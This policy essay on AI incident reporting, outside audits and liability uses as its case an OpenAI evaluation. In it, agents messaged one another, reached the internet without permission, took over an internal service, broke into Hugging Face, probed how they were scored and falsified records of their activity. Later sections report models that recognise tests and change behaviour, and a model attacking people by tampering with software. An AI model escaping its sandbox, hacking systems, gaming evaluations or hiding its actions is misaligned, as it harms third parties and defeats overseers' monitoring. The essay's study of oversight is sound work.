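| Late May | Agents in training runs leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
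| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar behaviour in an evaluation, but they decide not to stop it | Security staff on call |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | Leaders of the security response, who do not learn how significant the messages are |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume on a rebuilt service | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
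| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | The public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

Someone at OpenAI noticed a problem more than six weeks before the break-in, so the longest delays came after detection. The team that saw the messages in May and the leaders who handled the outage in July each had only some of the relevant information. Diagnosis took until 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that OpenAI had found the same stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue also lost OpenAI two weeks in which it could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

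The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited in two staff members from METR, the independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

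OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main cause, but METR, the outside team, concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. A repair that hid the answers better would not have removed that motive.

METR's team had six days on site. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from the last week of that period. Their review did not cover the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. They therefore learned a great deal about the agents but much less about why the company had missed the warnings. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

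OpenAI stopped training and using the model mainly responsible, and paused one stage of training for its newest models intended for release. It also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to evaluations like these. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. The new rule makes pausing the default, which is probably the most useful change, but OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and could drop it.

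In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that developers that had not reported similar failures, such as Google DeepMind and Meta, might still have had them. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

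### An incident below the legal threshold

California's emergency office told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena attribute this to the definition of a critical safety incident, which has the same four categories in California, New York and Illinois. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or the mass casualties of a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

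KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their own activity and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records it evaluated. This strengthens the case that the incident involved deception, though the state might still decide that the incident did not demonstrate enough extra risk.

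Companies therefore have to answer difficult questions about an incident before they know whether to report it, even though reports are meant to help answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches covers some of these cases, although it is less clear how the code applies to a prototype that a company never meant to release.

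A wider definition of what must be reported would have mattered more than a shorter deadline. If the team that noticed the agents' behaviour around 26 May had been required to report it, the state would have heard by about 10 June under California's 15-day deadline, a month before the break-in. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard by 29 May. Either date would have been early enough for someone to ask OpenAI why the runs were continuing.

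OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In Congress, a bill introduced two weeks before the break-in would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would decide which models to cover and would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

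### Readers who can act

A state emergency office is used to floods and wildfires, and may not have staff who can judge a report about an AI training run. SB 53 allows it to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the same clause does not mention the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because those summaries may contain the earliest signs of a danger to national security. Even if the office did recognise a danger, it would have no power under SB 53 to halt an experiment, and could only alert others and rely on the company or the federal government to act.

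The White House has begun to build a federal channel for reporting AI problems. In October 2026 the leaders of its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a defence official will set up a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

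The officials involved have more influence over AI companies than a state emergency office does. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, and it has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Until it defines what counts as an incident and how soon companies should disclose one, they have to guess what it will consider a delay.

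Threats of this kind can also make companies less candid. OpenAI's openness led a coalition of 15 states to demand information and California to sue in November. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders into future investigations affected judgement calls in drafting and editing its report, though it stands by its conclusions. Still, the law should not excuse harm whenever a company confesses. Aviation's protections for self-reporting exclude accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. AI law could similarly protect prompt reports of near misses while leaving companies fully responsible for injuries and for anything they conceal.

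### Is disclosure the safest first step?

Winter and Bullock would begin with transparency. They argue that even people who want much stricter rules should support it because it is politically achievable. Disclosure is a convincing first step for guarding against too much regulation, because a legislature that finds a reporting form useless can abolish it, and companies will have lost some staff time. Publishing a dangerous detail is the main mistake that nobody can reverse. SB 53 addresses this by letting developers remove sensitive passages, provided they generally explain the removal and keep the full text for five years.

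Disclosure is a much weaker protection against regulating too little. It works for dangers that give some warning and that somebody can still stop. Even then, a legislature that passes a disclosure law may think it has dealt with the problem when the law is only collecting reports of disasters that are already public. To be a good first step, a disclosure law needs to cover near misses, send the reports to people who understand them, and require a response by a set date. An authority that can order a short pause while it investigates could also act on a warning like the one in May.

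SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model. That is tolerable for a hosted service, which the developer can withdraw if readers find a serious mistake. For an open-weight model, the report should come out some weeks before the release, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

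## Can outside audits be trusted to find mistakes?

Readers of a company's safety report have to take most of it on trust. An auditor can ask for the underlying test results, repeat some of the tests and look for what the company left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing information cannot replace audits, because many important details are legitimately confidential and only experts can interpret them. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the idea. But accountants and product-testing laboratories already work in much the same way.

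### What an auditor can examine

| Subject | What the auditor wants to know | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether it can do dangerous things, and whether it behaves as the company says | The ability to run it, ideally without its usual safeguards, and for deeper checks its internal workings and training data |
| The company's procedures | Who can stop a test or delay a release, and how well the company protects its models from theft | Internal records, security systems and interviews with staff |
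| The company's promises | Whether it followed its own published safety framework | Records of the tests and decisions for a particular model |

An audit of the model alone would have missed much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and let the evaluation continue. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including models used only internally. An audit that checks whether a company kept its promises is the easiest to pass, because the company can promise very little.

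Auditors' access to a model makes a large difference to what they find. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams are too few to measure the size of the effect. Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products.

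Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, the highest anyone achieves today, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It gives auditors more internal information and relies less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. For now, auditors are better able to catch honest mistakes than deception.

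Even preparing for an outside review can reveal honest mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four break-ins occurred in evaluations that were built by the same outside partner and connected to the internet by mistake, so outside testers need checking too.

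### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they choose and pay. An auditor could work for one plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors evidently skipped measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type.

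Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
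3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeated ones earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges checked a sample of those plants as well, without telling the auditors in advance.

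| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported as just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, while the colleges found that 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives.

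About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Gujarat's regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

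Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped. They also think the changes depend on one another, since an auditor who gets a higher fee but is not checked can pocket the money. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Two years may have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the reform, for instance by colluding with the colleges.

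Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for AI auditors that can exclude bad ones. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat already had such an accreditation scheme under the old system, and the experiment there suggests that changing how auditors are paid is the more important reform.

Copying the whole experiment would be difficult. There are few leading developers and few qualified auditors to assign at random, and an auditor needs time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. A model's tendency to deceive is also harder to remeasure than sulphur dioxide. One substitute, from a theoretical paper by David Rahman that Duflo and colleagues cite, is for the person who hires an inspector to secretly change something and see whether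 the inspector reports it. An agency could do this by giving AI auditors a model with a planted flaw, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, and paying more to those who find it.

### Failures in finance and aviation

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks that bundled home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The agencies had badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once.

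The rating agencies' error was partly honest, but they had little reason to look for it. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single agency, where the team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so better information existed inside the agency. Regulators had made matters worse by writing ratings into the rules on what banks and funds could safely hold, so a mistaken rating led to the same mistake at every institution that relied on it.

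The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, as it has long done with manufacturers, because they have expertise that it lacks. The MAX had a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development but did not send the FAA documents detailing the change, and key FAA engineers did not know about it. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

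In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this certification work said they felt undue pressure. But delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA also decided too slowly after it had detected the danger. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

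AI auditors could easily assess an outdated version of a system, since developers often change models and their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### Private regulators with public goals

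Some reformers want governments to license private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to set detailed standards for AI and check whether developers meet them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve such bodies for three years at a time. A developer could have used a certificate from one of them as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The Great American AI Act would also rely on licensed auditors, and some bills would give auditors a role in approving models.

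The legal defence in SB 813 would have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification. But lawsuits can reveal what a certifier missed, so a strong defence makes the certifier's mistakes harder to find.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a broader scheme called regulatory markets. The government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from one of them but may choose which. The regulators compete on price and methods. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients miss the goal.

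Letting companies choose among several regulators looks attractive on the three criteria. The regulators would try different methods at once, and each could drop a bad method without waiting for a legislature. They could also pay market salaries for technical staff. But a company may prefer the regulator that scrutinizes it least.

Evidence from other industries supports that worry. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, the third-largest credit rating agency, took business from the two leaders, the leaders' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. But Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Competition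 seems to improve accuracy only when customers are paying for it, and only some are.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure outcomes, which should work for harms that happen often. If cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as much as those overseen by another, officials will soon know. Rare disasters are harder to judge this way. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance. The strict regulator has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, and the lax one still has a 90% chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, the government would have little evidence of which regulator was safer.

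For catastrophic risks, officials would therefore have to test the auditors' methods directly, by repeating some of their work or planting flaws for them to find. Auditors could still compete for money from a common fund, awarded according to how many flaws they find. That would keep the variety of methods in Hadfield and Clark's proposal without letting companies choose the most lenient auditor.

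### The accord of September 2026

The United States has so far taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A developer sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

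The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. They agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company faces no penalty under it for missing a deadline or ignoring its auditor. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, a company may also hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against.

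Each company will hire its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The board committee improves on that system because its members are supposed to be independent of the managers who run the controls. But the committee members still serve the company, and nobody will repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without first submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which it had never done before. AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release. Skipping one test is not evidence that a company has something to hide, but when access is voluntary, a company that does have something to hide can also skip a test.

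### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

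The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

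The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to an auditor, if the material could help attackers or belongs to someone else. But whichever account is true, other employees will now be more careful about what they tell METR. California's SB 53 offers them little help because its protections don't cover warnings to a private auditor. A contract or a law could specify what staff may show an auditor and forbid retaliation against staff who follow those rules.

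### Models that recognise tests

In Gujarat, plants knew the date of each audit and could run their pollution controls properly that day. AI models can sometimes do something similar. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that such awareness could help a deceptive model pass.

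A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The test catches nine in ten dangerous models, and safe models always pass. If this model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Suppose a dangerous model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test then catches only 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6% of dangerous models. A model that passes still has about a 19% chance of being dangerous, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

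That is the worst case, and real models don't always behave well when they suspect a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to the task by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. Failed tests are therefore still informative, although passes have become less so.

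Reading what a model writes is not enough to detect whether it recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

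Auditors with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the signs of test awareness and see whether the model then acts differently. They could also read a random sample of records from ordinary use, with users' details removed, which would resemble the colleges' unannounced visits in Gujarat. But suppressing test awareness depends on finding the right signals, and reading records uncovers harmful behaviour only after release. AISI also reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

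### When audits correct errors and when they certify them

An audit is most likely to correct errors if someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and if a second party repeats part of the work. The auditor needs access to internal records and to staff who can speak without fear. Someone who can delay a release or order a repair must also be required to respond to the findings by a set date. In Gujarat, for example, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity.

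Audits mostly approve mistakes instead of catching them when the company can choose a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor sees and advertise the result. The harm is greater if the law then grants privileges based on the audit, as bank regulators did with credit ratings, because other people stop checking for themselves. Until auditors have shown that they can find flaws planted to test them, legislators would do better to treat a clean audit as one piece of evidence than as a defence in court or a reason to drop other safeguards.

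Outsiders can judge an audit system by how often its auditors find something that a company then has to change. A low number could mean that the companies are careful, or that the auditors are passing companies that break the rules. In Gujarat, auditors passed 93% of plants on particulate emissions when more than half were over the limit, and nobody could have known this from the audit reports.

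## Does liability teach developers to avoid harm, and how fast?

When an auditor misses a danger, the people harmed may be the first to notice. They can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. LawAI therefore treats tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, as a way to prevent harm as well as respond to it.

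Courts use two main standards. Under **negligence**, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Under **strict liability**, the injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts apply this standard to activities such as blasting with explosives, and in a modified form to defective products.

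The liability standard determines who has to work out the right precaution. In a negligence case, the judge and jury must decide what a careful developer would have done. That is hard when safety methods change every year, but other developers learn from the verdict what courts expect. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know the right precaution, and the developer has reason to find it and to limit how widely it uses a risky system. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may deploy the system too widely.

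The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about a model's design and training is held by a few companies. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) adds that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies that expect the revenue. But a developer captures only part of a useful model's benefit, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back models that would have done more good than harm.

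### When lawsuits are not enough

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with rules set in advance in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Apart from administrative costs, the choice depends on three questions:

- **Who knows more about the risk?** If the firm knows more than the regulator, liability lets the firm use what it knows.
- **Can the injurer pay?** A firm has little reason to prevent losses larger than everything it owns.
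- **Will anyone sue?** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to hire a lawyer.

For frontier AI, the answer to the first question favours liability, and the answers to the other two often favour regulation. Shavell thought society should often use both, and that obeying a regulation should not automatically excuse a firm from paying for harm.

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million. Now suppose a precaution would halve the risk:

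| | Saving from the precaution | Worth buying for $8 million? | Worth buying for $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| Firm under strict liability | $5 million | No | No |
| Firm under negligence, if courts expect the precaution | $10 million | Yes | No |

Negligence does better here because a firm that takes the required care owes none of the $10 million, while under strict liability it saves only on the accidents it prevents. That advantage disappears if the court doesn't know about the precaution. It also disappears if victims have only a 50% chance of winning, since the firm then saves $5 million under negligence and $2.5 million under strict liability.

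A developer worth $500 billion could in principle pay for the whole loss, but its value would probably collapse after such a disaster, so victims might collect much less. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts and nobody left to sue.

### Can courts correct their own mistakes?

A statute that requires a specific precaution goes out of date when a better one appears. Under strict liability, a developer can switch to the better precaution without asking anyone. Courts also decide one dispute at a time, so a bad ruling affects few people at first, and later judges can limit it to cases with similar facts. State courts can copy one another's rules. In 1963 California's Supreme Court held the maker of a defective power tool strictly liable to a man the tool had injured, and most other states adopted similar rules over the following years.

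Precedent can also preserve mistakes. In 1847 Maryland's highest court adopted a rule that a victim who was even slightly careless could recover no damages. Nearly every other state has replaced that rule with one that divides the loss, but in 2013 the Maryland court kept it and left any change to the legislature. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traced one doctrine through 461 appeals over construction disputes between 1970 and 2005 and found that the states did not settle on a common rule. Judges can compare the rules that different courts use, but they do not necessarily end up with the better one.

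Proving causation is another obstacle. American courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused a particular victim's loss. Suppose a model raises the number of successful cyberattacks of some kind from 100 a year to 150. The model caused 50 of the attacks, but if nothing distinguishes those from the rest, each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused their loss. All 150 victims could lose their cases, and the developer would pay nothing.

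The public may learn little from even a strong case, because the parties usually settle and often keep the terms secret. LawAI adds that victims bear the losses first and must then go through a slow, expensive process. People with small individual losses may never sue.

### Asbestos, small aircraft and nuclear power

In 1930 a British government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers it examined, and Britain began to regulate the dust the next year. American workers had little recourse because workers' compensation laws stopped most of them from suing their employers. In 1933 Johns-Manville, a leading manufacturer, settled eleven claims for $30,000 after the workers' lawyer promised not to bring more. Forty years later, in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court first upheld strict liability against manufacturers that had failed to warn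 the people who handled their products.

Claims then came in faster than many companies could pay them. Johns-Manville's successor filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts later paid many victims 5% to 10% of the value it assigned to their claims. *Asbestos Litigation*, a RAND Corporation study by Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), estimated that about 730,000 people had made claims by 2002. Companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion, and claimants received about 42% of that after legal costs.

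The disease takes decades to appear, which explains part of the delay, but doctors had recognised it more than forty years before *Borel*. Concealment and legal barriers caused the rest of the delay. People would normally discover a cyberattack by an AI agent much sooner, but harm to children's learning could build up for years before anyone had grounds to sue.

Manufacturers of small aircraft, by contrast, complained that liability was too expensive. Their yearly liability costs rose from about $24 million in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s. American shipments fell from nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. Fuel prices, recessions and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales, so liability was only one cause. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 then barred most claims over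 aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that a plane became less likely to crash once it passed the age at which the 1994 act shields its manufacturer from lawsuits. If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping old planes safe, crashes should have become more likely. Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. Liability had therefore put some of the pressure to prevent crashes on the wrong party, and Congress, rather than the courts, corrected this after manufacturers had complained for years. Developers can control how a model behaves, but the hospital or bank that uses it can also prevent accidents, so making developers pay for everything could make those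 users less careful. The act has a useful exception that removes a manufacturer's protection if it knowingly misled the FAA about a relevant safety problem.

The possible loss from a nuclear accident is too large for private insurers to cover in full. In the 1950s, they would cover only $60 million per reactor. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government added $500 million and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years, while insurers gained experience, but has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

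Each American reactor site now carries $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident every reactor operator must contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, or $190 billion. An American accident on that scale would leave most of the loss to victims and taxpayers unless Congress acted.

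The liability cap let companies build reactors, but it also weakened their reason to prevent the largest accidents, so licensing had to compensate. But the shared fund gives each operator a reason to care how well the others run their plants, because all of them may have to pay for one operator's accident. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects reactors and compares their safety. Frontier developers could share losses in a similar way, although there are so few of them that one catastrophe might bankrupt the whole pool.

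### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He would apply strict liability to advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance. When a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, the court would add punitive damages, an award beyond the victim's loss. The award would reflect the part of the larger risk for which nobody could have paid compensation.

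A simple version of the calculation divides the expected *unpaid* harm by the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger. Suppose that chance is 10%:

- The $1 billion firm would leave $99 billion unpaid after a catastrophe. Its charge for the near miss would be 0.01 × $99 billion ÷ 0.1 = $9.9 billion, which it could not pay either.
- A $50 billion firm would leave $50 billion unpaid. Its charge would be 0.01 × $50 billion ÷ 0.1 = $5 billion, which it could pay.

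The method therefore works best on rich developers and on dangers that usually give a warning. Weil's insurance requirement is meant for firms that cannot pay. If the $1 billion firm had to buy $100 billion of cover, the premium would be $1 billion even if the insurer made no profit, so the firm would go ahead only if the system was worth more than that.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages this large. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful. For a near miss that did $10 million of damage, that suggests a limit of about $90 million, far below $5 billion. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. A legislature might do better to set the charges by statute, so that developers know them in advance.

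Weil's method also requires a jury to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that did not happen. This is the kind of forecasting that liability was supposed to avoid, although the jury would at least have a real accident to study. The method seems most useful for penalizing developers who ignored warnings, because a court can see what they knew and how long they waited.

### New liability rules in Europe and Congress

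The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Europeans still have a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets courts ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for products already on the market. A business attacked by another company's AI during a test would have to rely on national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European rules after recent incidents with AI agents,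 including some before commercial release.

The most ambitious US proposal is the draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill would also create federal safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised civil penalties for violations, which punish a developer but do not by themselves compensate anyone. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service).

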